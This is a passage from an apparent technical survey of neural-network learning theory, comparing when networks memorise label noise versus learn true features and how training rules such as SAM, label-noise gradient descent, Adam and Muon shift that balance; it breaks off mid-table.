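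They could explain such behaviour exactly only for a kernel model, whose features stay fixed, as in a network in the lazy regime. In their artificial data, a share ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and in high dimensions it splits into two parts. A linear part, of strength A, learns the rule. The remainder, of strength B, responds almost only when the two inputs are identical, so it can store a training label without affecting predictions elsewhere, much like a private noise direction in the two-patch model.

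With squared loss and no added penalty on the weights, stopping early improves the test error exactly when

A/B > 1 / (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

For ε = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.69. It doesn't depend on the number of examples per dimension or the size of the initialisation. After complete training, the model makes the same predictions on new inputs as a linear rule fitted with a penalty of B/A on large weights. If B/A is too small, fitting the random labels distorts the linear part, and training should stop early. If B/A is too large, the model learns the rule too weakly, so every further step helps. When the two sides are equal, the fully trained model has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

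Even when stopping early helps, the gain can be small. For one kernel, with A/B = 0.53, the levels marked on the map of gains are between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová contrast their result with earlier analyses of shallow feature-learning networks, including that of Han and colleagues, in which fitting the wrong labels eventually hurts. For the two-patch model, much of the contrast comes from the reused noise in the test inputs. The contrast with the fully connected networks of Montanari and Urbani is more serious, because those networks overfit late in training without any such reuse. Nobody has yet shown how deep networks acquire features that let them store wrong labels harmlessly.

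## Fully connected networks: whether features or memorised noise come first

In the two-patch model, signal and noise reach a neuron separately. In a fully connected network without patches, every neuron receives the whole input at once and has to find the signal among all d coordinates. To study this, theorists often use inputs with no structure at all, where x is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a number that depends on x through a single direction,

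y = φ(⟨u, x⟩) + ε,

where u is an unknown vector of length 1, φ is a function such as z² and ε is label noise. This is called a single-index model. In a multi-index model, the label depends on k directions, with k much smaller than d.

The signal is now z = ⟨u, x⟩, and the rest of the input is noise. The signal has typical size 1 and the noise has length about √d, so the SNR is 1/√d. The quantity n·SNR², which gave the ratio of signal to noise coefficients in the two-patch ReLU network, becomes n/d, the number of examples per dimension. The comparison is loose because the examples no longer share a fixed signal vector.

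Whether the first gradient step moves a neuron along u also depends on the function φ. The step is roughly along the average of yᵢxᵢ, whose component along u is the average of y·z. For y = z this is 1. For y = z² it is the average of z³, which is 0, so the first step has no component along u. Researchers describe this with the information exponent, which is the lowest degree among the polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on that appear in φ. A function with a linear part has exponent 1, and z² has exponent 2.

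### Features first, overfitting much later

Montanari and Urbani analyse a single-index model in which φ has a linear part. The network's output is the average of aᵣσ(⟨wᵣ, x⟩) over m neurons. Each first-layer vector wᵣ keeps length 1, all output weights start at the same value a₀, and both layers train with squared loss in very small steps. The network has more weights than examples. In the main illustration, n/(md) is fixed at 0.3, so a network with m = 1,000 neurons has 300 examples per dimension.

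If a₀ doesn't grow with m, training has three periods:

| Time | Training error | Test error | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Falls | Falls equally | Order 1 |
| Between 1 and m | Falls slowly | Roughly constant | Grow, but stay well below √m |
| Order m and later | Falls to zero | Rises | Grow to order √m |

When m is large, the output weight a and the component v of each neuron along u describe the whole network during the first period. These two numbers follow two ordinary differential equations. At v = 0, the rate of change of v is proportional to the linear part of φ, so the neurons start turning towards u immediately. The next table gives numerical solutions for one of the paper's examples, in which φ equals the activation function, 84% of φ's variance is linear and the label noise has standard deviation 0.3. Errors are half the mean squared error, so the lowest possible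 error is 0.045.

| Time | Component v along u | Output weight a | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 1.30 | 0.06 |

Memorising the label noise takes longer because it requires large output weights. By Peter Bartlett's 1996 theorem, a network like this can fit pure label noise of standard deviation τ only if its average output weight is at least of order τ√(n/d). With 300 examples per dimension and τ = 0.3, this minimum is about 5.2 if the constant is 1, whereas an output weight of 1 is enough to represent the signal. After the first period, the output weights increase at a rate of only about 1/m, so they take a time of order m to change noticeably.

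In the third period, the component v falls to order 1/√m, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. Since a grows to order √m, the product a·v stays of order 1, and the network keeps the linear part of φ but loses the rest. In the example above, their formula gives a final test error between 0.13 and 0.15, about three times the best possible. Training should therefore stop at the end of the first period. If n/(md) stays fixed, a larger network overfits later, but it also has more examples.

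Most of these results come from dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics that describes a large system with equations for a few averages. To simplify these equations, Montanari and Urbani treat the network's error on each example as a Gaussian random function of the weights, with the correct mean and covariance. They solve the equations numerically and work out their behaviour for large m. Simulations of actual two-layer networks in 200 dimensions closely followed the predicted curves.

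The proven results are much weaker than the physics calculation. One bounds the gap between training and test error by a constant times (a₀ + a₁t)²/√m, where a₁ is another constant, so there is no overfitting before a time of order m^(1/4). For m = 10,000 that time is of order 10, while the physics calculation puts overfitting at a time of order 10,000. A second result shows that a real network follows the equations of the first period up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). There is no proof that the network later unlearns features.

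### Fitting every label in one step

The order is reversed in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*. Inputs with label +1 lie around μ₁ or −μ₁, and inputs with label −1 lie around μ₂ or −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal and equally long. The noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and a small constant fraction of the training labels is flipped. The theorem requires ‖μ‖² to be at least of order n^0.51·√d and d to be at least of order n²‖μ‖². Together, these conditions imply that d is at least of order n^5.02, or about 10¹⁰ for 100 examples.

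The step size must be large relative to the starting weights, so that the first step practically overwrites them. Each neuron is then a sum of the training inputs that activated it, multiplied by their labels. Adding up many neurons gives an output close to

(η/8n) · ⟨Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, x⟩,

which is the simple linear rule that memorised the training set in the two-patch model. It fits every training label, flipped or not, but like any linear rule it fails on new XOR data. The test error after one step is within a vanishing distance of 50%.

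Later steps separate the opposite clusters. A neuron with a positive output weight starts with random weights that, by chance, activate it on slightly more examples around μ₁ than around −μ₁, or the reverse. The difference is typically of order √n examples. If it favours μ₁, the neuron leans slightly towards μ₁ after one step, which is enough to activate it on the rest of the μ₁ cluster. In the −μ₁ cluster, it stays active only on the half that activated it at the start. The net push towards μ₁ therefore grows from about √n examples to about n/8, ignoring flipped labels.

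Neurons with a negative output weight gradually come to respond much less to μ₁ than neurons with a positive one. Measured in units of the first step's effect, the average response to μ₁ after t steps grows like t for neurons with a positive output weight. For those with a negative output weight, it stays below about 1 + t·√(log n/n), up to constants, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and 15 steps, and ignoring constants, the response is 15 for the positive neurons and at most about 1.5 for the negative ones.

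The theorem guarantees a test error near zero from about a constant times n^0.01 steps until √n steps, while the network still fits all the flipped labels. This late jump from chance to good accuracy is known as grokking, after a 2022 experiment with small transformers on arithmetic tasks. Many explanations rely on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but here grokking occurs without one. The limit of √n steps comes from the proof, which requires the factors gᵢ of all examples to be almost equal. The network's behaviour after √n steps is an open question.

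### A direction that appears in the curvature of the loss

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study networks that partially overfit before they find the signal. They fix the numbers of neurons and signal directions and let n and d grow with a fixed ratio n/d. In a multi-index model, they call a direction easy if a fixed number of gradient steps can find it. A direction is hard if the label, however transformed, gives no information about the average signal along it, even when the other directions are known. For instance, if y is a symmetric function of z₁ and z₂, then z₁ + z₂ is generally easy and z₁ − z₂ is hard. For y = z², the only direction is hard because z and −z give the same label.

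The weights provably remain uncorrelated with the hard directions after any fixed number of steps. They still change during these steps, so they partly fit the noise in the training inputs. Eventually the gradient becomes small, and further progress depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downwards, so a small displacement in that direction grows exponentially during training.

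For a single neuron, the Hessian has the form

H = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where cᵢ depends on the label and on the neuron's current response to example i. A simple case shows how it can reveal u. Suppose y = z², the weights are tiny, and the activation behaves like z²/2 near zero. With the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear above, cᵢ is −min(yᵢ, 1). With unlimited data, the curvature is then −0.91 along u and −0.52 in every other direction.

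With limited data, chance correlations among the inputs spread the other eigenvalues into a wide band around −0.52. If the band is wide enough, it covers the eigenvalue for u. The directions of steepest downward curvature are then combinations of noise, and moving along them only improves the fit to the training set. As n/d grows, the band narrows, and above a threshold one eigenvalue separates from it, whose eigenvector has a definite component along u.

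Montanari and Wang calculated this threshold for y = z² and two smooth activations, GeLU and Quad. GeLU is a smooth version of the ReLU, and Quad is 9(1 − e^(−z²/9)), which is close to z² near zero. They then trained single neurons in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, with 60 runs per setting. They counted a run as successful if the correlation with u reached 0.5.

| Activation | Threshold at the start | After 10 steps | Long-run prediction | Jump in success rate |
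|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.0 | Around 6 |
| Quad | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | Around 3.6 |

The threshold rises during the first steps, when the neuron only overfits on this target, so early memorisation seems to make the signal harder to find later. The neuron also needs many more examples than a suitable spectral algorithm, which estimates u from a matrix like H but with well-chosen coefficients cᵢ. In 4,000 dimensions, the spectral algorithm needs 2,000 examples (0.5 per dimension), while the GeLU neuron needs 24,000.

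Above the threshold, training shows grokking. With d = 5,000, the GeLU neuron did not learn the signal at n/d = 5. At n/d = 10 the training loss fell first, and the test loss followed after about 300 steps. At n/d = 15 the test loss followed after about 100 steps, and at n/d = 50 the network learned quickly, with almost no gap between the two losses. The delay near the threshold makes sense because the starting weights have a component of about 1/√d along u (here 1/71), which grows slowly when the eigenvalue has barely separated from the band.

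The Hessian results are theorems, though the long-run threshold assumes that the early dynamics settle down. The inference from the Hessian to later training is a hypothesis, which the simulations support. The theorems require an activation with a bounded second derivative, so they don't cover ReLU.

### What decides the order

The number of examples per dimension seems to matter most. The table compares the three results using n·SNR², which is n‖μ‖²/d for the XOR clusters.

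| Result | n·SNR² | Signal visible in the average of yᵢxᵢ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montanari and Urbani | 0.3m, so large for wide networks | Yes | Signal, then label noise |
| XOR clusters | Below 1/n | No | All labels, then signal |
| Montanari and Wang, y = z² | Constant | No | Partial overfitting, then signal above the threshold |

The first two results differ in both columns, so they alone can't show which difference matters. But a network can learn a signal before it memorises noise even when that signal is absent from the first gradient. At n/d = 50, Montanari and Wang's neuron learned z² with hardly any overfitting. Frei and co-authors also analysed XOR clusters with flipped labels, using longer cluster means. Their network reached perfect accuracy on the true labels while its training error was still close to the flip rate. In the two-patch model, the signal is present in the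 first gradient, but a network still memorises noise first if n·SNR² is small enough.

Large initial output weights can remove the feature-learning period. If Montanari and Urbani's network starts with output weights of order √m, it learns the best linear approximation within a time of order 1/m. This approximation has an error of 0.13 in the example from the second table. The neurons then turn a long way, but at right angles to u. The training error falls while the test error doesn't improve. With this lazy start, the network reaches the large weights needed for memorisation before it learns any nonlinear part of the signal.

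In the XOR experiments, a smaller step size relative to the starting weights delayed both overfitting and generalisation without changing their order. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) finds a larger effect of step size in networks whose width N grows in proportion to n and d. These networks are trained for two gradient steps of sizes N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2. The second step adds α₂/(1/2 − α₁) separate directions to the weights, rounded down. This gives four directions when both exponents are 0.4, and one when α₁ = 0.2 and α₂ = 0.4.

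Whether these directions contain signal depends on the data used for the second step. With fresh examples, the network can learn only directions in which the target has a linear part. If the second step reuses the first batch, the network can also learn some directions in which the target has no linear part. This is probably because the first step stores a little of each label in the network's response to that example, so the second gradient contains powers of the label. For example, the target y = z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z, but y³ is correlated with it. A little memorisation can help a network find the signal in such cases. It doesn't help with y = z², because no power of that label correlates with z.

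### When turning towards a few directions hurts

So far, turning neurons towards a few directions has always helped on new data, because the label depended on only a few. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022), Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues studied targets that depend on all directions equally. Their inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is a random function that may be rough or smooth. A ReLU network in the feature-learning regime fits n examples with at most about n distinct neuron directions. Each neuron adds a sharp bend to the output, whereas the lazy solution adds up smoother functions.

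For a sufficiently smooth target, the calculation gives a test error proportional to n^(−(d+2)/(d−1)) with feature learning and n^(−2d/(d−1)) in the lazy regime. With d = 5, ten times as many examples reduce the error by a factor of about 56 with feature learning and 316 in the lazy regime. The two rates are equal if the target is rough. The derivation isn't a full proof, but simulations matched its predictions.

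On standard image collections, including CIFAR-10, fully connected networks also had a lower test error in the lazy regime. Petrini and colleagues attribute this to the lazy networks being less sensitive to small deformations of an image, such as a slight stretch, which shouldn't change its class. They measured how much the output changed when a deformation moved each pixel by about one position, compared with random changes of the same size. The lazy networks were consistently less sensitive by this measure. This evidence is a correlation, and the lazy regime's advantage doesn't carry over to convolutional networks, where feature learning usually improves accuracy and makes the output more stable under deformations.

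*Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (Yeom, Ha and Lee, 2026) compares intermediate strengths of feature learning. It multiplies a network's output by a constant c and divides the learning rate by c, so a smaller c means stronger feature learning. Standard convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-100 to at least 99% training accuracy, and every network had its highest test accuracy at an intermediate c. In one case, test accuracy rose from 53.57% at the usual c = 1, with the best learning rate, to 59.76% at c = 1/16. Feature learning was thus too weak at the usual setting, but reducing c below its best value lowered accuracy again.

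Yeom and colleagues' explanation uses a two-layer ReLU network on data without patches, x = yμ + ξ. With small starting weights, the neurons first line up with the average training input of their class, to within an angle proportional to the square root of the initialisation scale. The loss falls mainly after that, while the neurons change direction little. But the class average still contains some noise, which tilts it away from the signal μ. With n₊ examples in the class, the tangent of the angle between them is about σ_p√(d/n₊)/‖μ‖. Yeom and colleagues call it over-alignment when the neurons follow the class average so closely that they also copy its noise.

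To formalise the trade-off, they consider all directions at least as close to the class average as the trained network is guaranteed to be. They then split the network's excess test error (its error above the best possible) into the excess error of the best direction in this set and the amount by which the network does worse than that direction. The first part shrinks as the starting weights grow, but only because the set becomes larger. The decomposition alone therefore doesn't show that the total error is lowest at an intermediate scale of starting weights, although it was in their simulation.

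The theorem also assumes that any two training inputs, once multiplied by their labels, point in broadly the same direction. In high dimensions this requires a very strong signal. With d = 10,000, 50 examples in the class and σ_p = 1, the signal length must be at least of order 14. At that length the class average is about 45 degrees away from the signal, but a classifier that uses the average makes almost no mistakes, because the signal's component along it is about ten standard deviations of the noise. Over-alignment may explain the results on CIFAR-100, but it would cause very few errors on the data the theorem covers.

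## Choosing the training rule: what it does to signal, noise and spurious features

Most of the results so far are for plain gradient descent. Other training rules change the factors in gradient descent's updates, so a network trained on the same data can learn the signal under one rule and memorise noise under another.

### Flipping labels at random in every step

A network eventually memorises labels that stay wrong throughout training. Huang and colleagues study label-noise gradient descent, which instead draws new flips at every step, switching each label's class with probability p for that step only. Flipping a label reverses the sign of that example's contribution to the update.

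In their squared-ReLU network, a step multiplies a noise coefficient that has outgrown its starting value by about

- 1 + A·gᵢ if the label is correct,
- 1 − A·(1 − gᵢ) if it is flipped,

where A = 2ησ_p²d/(nm) and gᵢ is the factor for the correct label. The average push is proportional to gᵢ − p. Growth therefore stalls near gᵢ = p, where the output on the example is log((1 − p)/p), or 2.2 for p = 0.1.

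The same flips affect the signal coefficient, but its update averages them over all examples, so it fluctuates much less than a noise coefficient. Because growth is multiplicative, fluctuations can shrink a coefficient even when its average push is zero. In the earlier simulation with 200 examples, A was 0.125 and p was 0.1. At gᵢ = 0.1, nine ordinary steps and one flipped step multiply a noise coefficient by 1.0125⁹ × 0.8875 = 0.992. The noise coefficients therefore settle where gᵢ is slightly above p on average, and at that point the signal still receives a small positive push.

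In this estimate, the signal's later growth is proportional to the square of the step size, whereas the paper's proof gives a rate proportional to the step size itself. So the benefit may depend more on large steps than the theorem suggests. The estimate also suggests that label smoothing, which replaces the random flips with their average, would not have the same effect. Huang and colleagues note that the two methods agree in expectation but can train differently.

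At the low SNRs where plain gradient descent has a test error of at least 24%, label-noise gradient descent provably has a test error of at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for a constant C. This bound is useful only if d is well above n² or C is large. For example, it is 2·exp(−C) when d = 10,000 and n = 100.

With label-noise gradient descent, the training loss stays at a constant level. In the simulation it oscillated around 0.5 while test accuracy kept improving, so a low training loss can't be used to decide when to stop. For a particular choice of target loss, label-noise gradient descent also needs about 1/(n·SNR²) times as many steps to generalise as plain gradient descent needs to fit the data, or ten times as many at n·SNR² = 0.1.

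Huang and colleagues also trained a VGG-16 network on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the images (their high-frequency Fourier components). Label-noise gradient descent gave the higher test accuracy at every noise level, and the gap widened as the noise increased. This matches the theory, although the noise was artificial here too.

### Other ways of holding back noise

**Sharpness-aware minimisation** (SAM) looks for solutions where small changes in the weights hardly raise the loss. Each step first moves the weights a distance τ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* that this prevents a two-layer ReLU network from learning noise early in training.

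The update rule suggests how shifting the weights uphill on the loss can limit noise learning. The shift lowers the response of a class's neurons to the noise vectors of that class. When noise dominates the gradient and each batch has B examples, the response falls by about τσ_p√d/√(mB). If this drop exceeds the neuron's current response, the neuron is inactive at the shifted weights, so the slope σ′ is zero and the example adds nothing to the noise coefficient.

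For d = 10,000, σ_p = 1, m = B = 10 and starting weights of size 0.0001, a typical noise response is 0.01. A distance of τ = 0.003 lowers it by 0.03, which switches off nearly all neurons on the noise. A typical response to a signal of length 5 is 0.0005, and it falls by only about 0.0004. If this response turns negative, examples of the other class activate the neuron and still push it in the same direction along the signal.

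Chen and colleagues use inputs with P patches, one containing signal and the rest noise. For SGD they find the familiar ReLU threshold, which compares n‖μ‖⁴ with dP⁴σ_p⁴. With everything else fixed, the signal length ‖μ‖ must grow like d^(1/4) to stay above this threshold, so going from 10,000 to 100 million dimensions requires a signal ten times as long. With SAM, the required length grows only logarithmically in d.

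Huang and colleagues point out that their own rule, label flipping, doesn't require even that condition. This doesn't show that label flipping tolerates weaker signals than SAM, because the two data models differ. Chen and colleagues let the noise overlap with μ, so a very short signal would be smaller than the noise's random component along μ. Huang and colleagues remove that component. Label flipping does take less computation, since SAM calculates two gradients per step.

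**Per-example gradient regularisation** adds a penalty to the loss, λ/2 times the average squared length of the gradients of the individual examples. Meng, Cao and Zou (2023), in *Per-Example Gradient Regularization Improves Learning Signals from Noisy Data*, derive its effect on a squared-ReLU network. Early in training, it multiplies the growth rates by

- 1 − λ‖μ‖²/m for the signal,
- 1 − λ‖ξᵢ‖²/m for the noise.

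The paper sets λ = 1/(σ_p√d). With d = 10,000, σ_p = 1 and m = 10, the noise factor is 1 − 10 = −9, so the noise responses shrink. For a signal of length 2, the factor is 0.996, so the signal grows almost as fast as before. Once the signal coefficient is large enough, the penalty must be switched off so that the network can fit the data. Stage two then proceeds as in plain gradient descent, but starts with the signal stronger than the noise.

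Penalising the length of the average gradient instead doesn't work nearly as well. Each noise vector enters the average with weight 1/n, so the penalty's suppression of noise learning weakens by a factor of n, while its suppression of signal learning weakens only by a factor of two. In simulations, this version failed to suppress memorisation.

Under the theorem, test error falls to zero as a power of n with the penalty and is at least 1/201 without it. That lower bound is only about 0.5%, which is weak evidence of failure, so the simulations matter more. With 20 examples, 400 dimensions and a signal of length 1, only the per-example penalty brought test accuracy close to 100% at every noise level. The formula above doesn't fully explain this, because at σ_p = 1 and the simulations' λ of 0.01, the noise factor is 0.6, which slows memorisation but doesn't reverse it. The penalty also raised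 the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on clean MNIST test images when noise was added to the training images.

**Noisy private gradient descent** adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_b to every gradient to protect privacy. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, the activation is nearly flat below a threshold κ, and plain gradient descent leaves the signal response in that region. The added noise moves the weights randomly, typically changing the signal response by ησ_b√t·‖μ‖ after t steps. Once this change reaches κ, the signal response grows at its full rate.

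The noise thus makes a network with a high activation exponent behave much like an ordinary ReLU network, in which the signal keeps a fixed share. Starting with larger weights might have a similar effect, but the theorem for plain gradient descent doesn't cover that case.

The private rule has the advantage only when 1/SNR lies between n^(1/q) and √n, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For q = 3 and n = 100, this means an SNR between 0.1 and 0.215. With q = 3, the ratio of the two limits is n^(1/6), so if the omitted factors narrow the range by a factor of 10, no SNR meets both limits when there are fewer than a million examples. Training must also stop before the accumulated noise overwhelms the signal.

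In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, a signal of length 1 and σ_p = 0.5, test accuracy was 95% with the added noise and 75% without it. The paper contrasts this result with work by Ding and co-authors, who found that private training needs a higher SNR than ordinary training to learn the signal.

The table compares the four theorems. Conditions omit constants and logarithms, and p in the SAM row is the share of permanently flipped labels.

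| Rule | Activation | Condition on the signal | Test error with the rule | Test error without it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-noise gradient descent | Squared ReLU | SNR below 1/√n | At most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) | At least 24% | More steps, high training loss |
| SAM | ReLU | ‖μ‖ at least constant | Close to p | At least p + 10% if n‖μ‖⁴ is below dP⁴σ_p⁴ | Two gradients per step |
| Per-example gradient penalty | Squared ReLU | ‖μ‖ + ‖μ‖⁴ far below σ_p√d | Vanishes as n grows | At least 0.5% | Choosing λ and when to switch off |
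| Private gradient descent | Flat, then linear | 1/SNR between n^(1/q) and √n | At most 1% | At least 11% | Early stopping |

### Why Adam can memorise more noise and still learn richer features

Adam is the default training rule for many networks. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. In the first step this ratio is just the sign of the gradient, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount η. Many analyses replace Adam with sign descent, a simpler rule that uses only the gradient's sign at every step.

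*Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) constructs a data model in which this equal treatment is harmful. The signal has size 1 and occupies one coordinate. The noise occupies s randomly chosen coordinates, where s is of order √d/n², and each noise patch also contains a weak copy of the signal with the wrong sign.

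Two training examples rarely have noise in the same coordinate, so the gradient along a noise coordinate usually comes from only one of the n examples and is small. This slows the learning of noise in gradient descent, but not in sign descent, which moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, η. Sign descent also favours vectors spread over many coordinates. One step raises a neuron's response to the signal by η, but can raise its response to a noise vector by η times the sum of that vector's absolute entries.

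For d = 100 million and n = 10, s is about 100. With entries of size 0.1 (ignoring logarithms), the noise has length 1, like the signal. But the absolute values of its entries add up to about 8, so the response to noise rises eight times as fast as the response to the signal.

Zou and colleagues prove that gradient descent and Adam both reach zero training error, but gradient descent has almost no test error while Adam does no better than chance. Adam fails because of the wrong-sign copies. As the shoe neurons fit the noise patches of shoes, they also learn the copy of +μ in those patches, so the real signal in a new cup activates them. Weight decay doesn't fix this in the two-layer network, but with a convex objective, such as a linear model with logistic loss, any amount of weight decay leads both rules to the same solution.

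Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about Adam in *The Rich and the Simple*. Their inputs form three Gaussian clusters. Class −1 has one cluster on the left, and class +1 has two on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. The best boundary is bent, but a vertical line separates the classes fairly well.

The theory assumes unlimited data and a ReLU network with fixed output weights. In one of the paper's illustrations, a neuron for class +1 that points 20 degrees above the horizontal axis is activated by both right-hand clusters, whose vertical pushes largely cancel. By the paper's gradient formula, the total push points only about 6 degrees above the axis. Gradient descent therefore turns the neuron towards the axis. All neurons end up horizontal, so the boundary is straight. Sign descent makes the two components of the step equal in size,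 so the neuron ends at 45 degrees. Neurons that start below the axis end at −45 degrees, and the resulting boundary is bent.

This improves ordinary test accuracy very little, by 0.32 percentage points in one simulation. The difference is larger when a spurious feature changes between training and testing. Vasudeva and colleagues added a coloured patch to MNIST digits and switched the colours at test time. Accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD.

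They also stacked digits on top of photographs of cars and trucks, where the digit was a spurious feature that agreed with the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD, so both networks relied mostly on the digits. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 84.7% with Adam and 71.0% with SGD. The network trained with Adam had learned more of the signal in its hidden layers, but its predictions before retraining made little use of it. Adam also gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text benchmarks.

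In both papers, the normalised step strengthens directions with small gradients. Those directions are private noise in Zou and colleagues' data, but they belong to a second true feature in Vasudeva and colleagues' theory, where unlimited data also means there is no training noise to memorise. Whether Adam helps therefore depends on whether the weak directions in the training data carry over to new examples.

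Sign descent also depends on the choice of coordinates, which doesn't matter for gradient descent. A signal of length 20 in a single coordinate gains 20η per step under sign descent. Spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, the same signal could gain up to 2,000η. Zou and colleagues say their assumption of a one-coordinate signal can be relaxed, but they describe the data model as an extreme case.

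### Muon and the spurious pixel

Muon is a newer optimizer that normalises whole directions instead of single weights. A layer's gradient is a matrix that can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to approximately 1, so the weights move about equally far along each of the corresponding directions.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath's *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) builds on earlier results to compare gradient descent with a simplified Muon in a two-layer linear network. From a small start, gradient descent learns the components of the task one after another, and a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. Under the simplified Muon, both layers grow at the same constant speed along every component. Their product grows in proportion to the square of time, so a component of strength s takes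 time proportional to √s. For components of strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one, whereas Muon takes twice as long to learn the stronger one.

One test of this used a convolutional network on MNIST digits. Each training image also had one bright pixel whose position revealed the digit. The digit's shape and the pixel each predicted every training label, but the ordinary test images had only the shape. SGD relied on the shape alone for much longer, whereas Muon began to use the pixel early. In the main experiment, with the pixel at full intensity, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel.

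Muon overtook SGD as the pixel became brighter. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which is the shape when the pixel is faint and the spurious pixel when it is bright. Muon learns both at once, which is worse than learning the shape first but better than learning the pixel first. This limits the conclusion of Vasudeva and colleagues, because the benchmarks on which Adam did well have spurious features that SGD learns very easily. However, the comparison uses peak accuracy, so it assumes that training stops at the right time.

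Muon also generalised worse on two artificial tasks with a shared structure. In one, a small transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. It handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2 when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon.

The same reasoning suggests that Muon should memorise more noise in the two-patch model. The signal's gradient is strong because many examples add to it, and Muon removes that advantage by equalising gradient strengths. None of these papers proves this, but Dragutinović and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and co-authors in which the language model GPT-2 memorised more with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

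Other results favour Muon. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) analyses a model that stores facts, some much rarer than others. Gradient descent learns the rare facts less well as the data becomes more unbalanced, while Muon learns all of them about equally. This is consistent with the pixel experiment, because rare facts are true features with weak gradients. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also finds that Muon has an advantage over SGD, and links it to wider margins and hidden layers that use more directions. The evidence against Muon comes from small models, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open whether it holds at larger scale.

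### Large learning rates

A simpler change is to increase the step size η (the learning rate). In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) find that this makes networks rely less on spurious features. They attribute the effect to confident mistakes on the minority group.

Suppose a network has learned only the spurious feature and gives an output of size k in that feature's direction. The loss is log(1 + e^(−k)) on majority examples and log(1 + e^k) on minority examples. The table shows the minority's contribution when it makes up 10% of the data.

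| Output size k | Minority's share of the loss | Minority's share of the factors gᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 23% |
| 2.2 | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 87% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

At k = 2.2, the two groups' pushes along the spurious feature cancel, and a network that uses only this feature ends up there when trained with small steps. Large steps can carry the output past that point. The minority then dominates the gradient and pushes the weights away from the spurious feature, much as upweighting the minority examples would. Barsbey and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two groups' losses grows exponentially with k, but they don't prove that large steps make k large enough or that the network then learns the signal.

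The experiments cover more settings than the theory. Accuracy on data without the spurious correlation rose with the learning rate for parities, several altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, CelebA and Waterbirds. The networks ranged from small fully connected ones to a vision transformer. Within a dataset, this accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the batch loss that minority examples reached during training, as the explanation predicts. Large learning rates did at least as well as an adaptive version of SAM and changes to batch size, momentum and weight penalties. They stop helping when training becomes unstable, and Barsbey and colleagues excluded rates at which any run diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy.

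### Which rule for which data

The table lists the rules these results favour for each kind of data. None of the results covers data with both strong private noise and a dominant spurious feature, where the recommendations about Adam would conflict.

| Data | Favoured rule | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong private noise, correct labels | Label-noise gradient descent or a per-example gradient penalty | Theorems for two-layer squared-ReLU networks, and experiments on images with added noise |
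| Strong private noise, some permanently wrong labels | SAM | Theorem for two-layer ReLU networks, with supporting experiments |
| Moderate SNR and a need for privacy | Private gradient descent, stopped early | Theorem for a narrow range and a simulation, but other work points the other way |
| Signal in few coordinates, noise in many | Gradient descent rather than Adam | Theorem for an extreme data model |
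| Several true features, some weak or rare | Adam or Muon, or data augmentation | Theorems for simple models, and experiments with mixed results for Muon |
| Spurious feature much stronger than the signal | Adam, Muon or a large learning rate | Consistent experiments for Adam and large learning rates, fewer for Muon, and little theory |
| Spurious feature weaker than the signal | SGD, stopped at its best validation accuracy | One set of MNIST experiments and theory for linear networks |

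## Checking a prediction by simulation and judging whether it applies to a real network

Much of the advice on training rules rests on theorems with unspecified constants, which can move a boundary far at moderate sizes. A simulation of the two-patch model shows where the boundary lies for a particular network, and usually takes at most a few minutes on a laptop. A reader can start from the settings published in papers by Kou and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Han and colleagues (*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*).

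| | Kou and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | Squared ReLU | ReLU |
| Training examples n | 20 | 200 | 100 |
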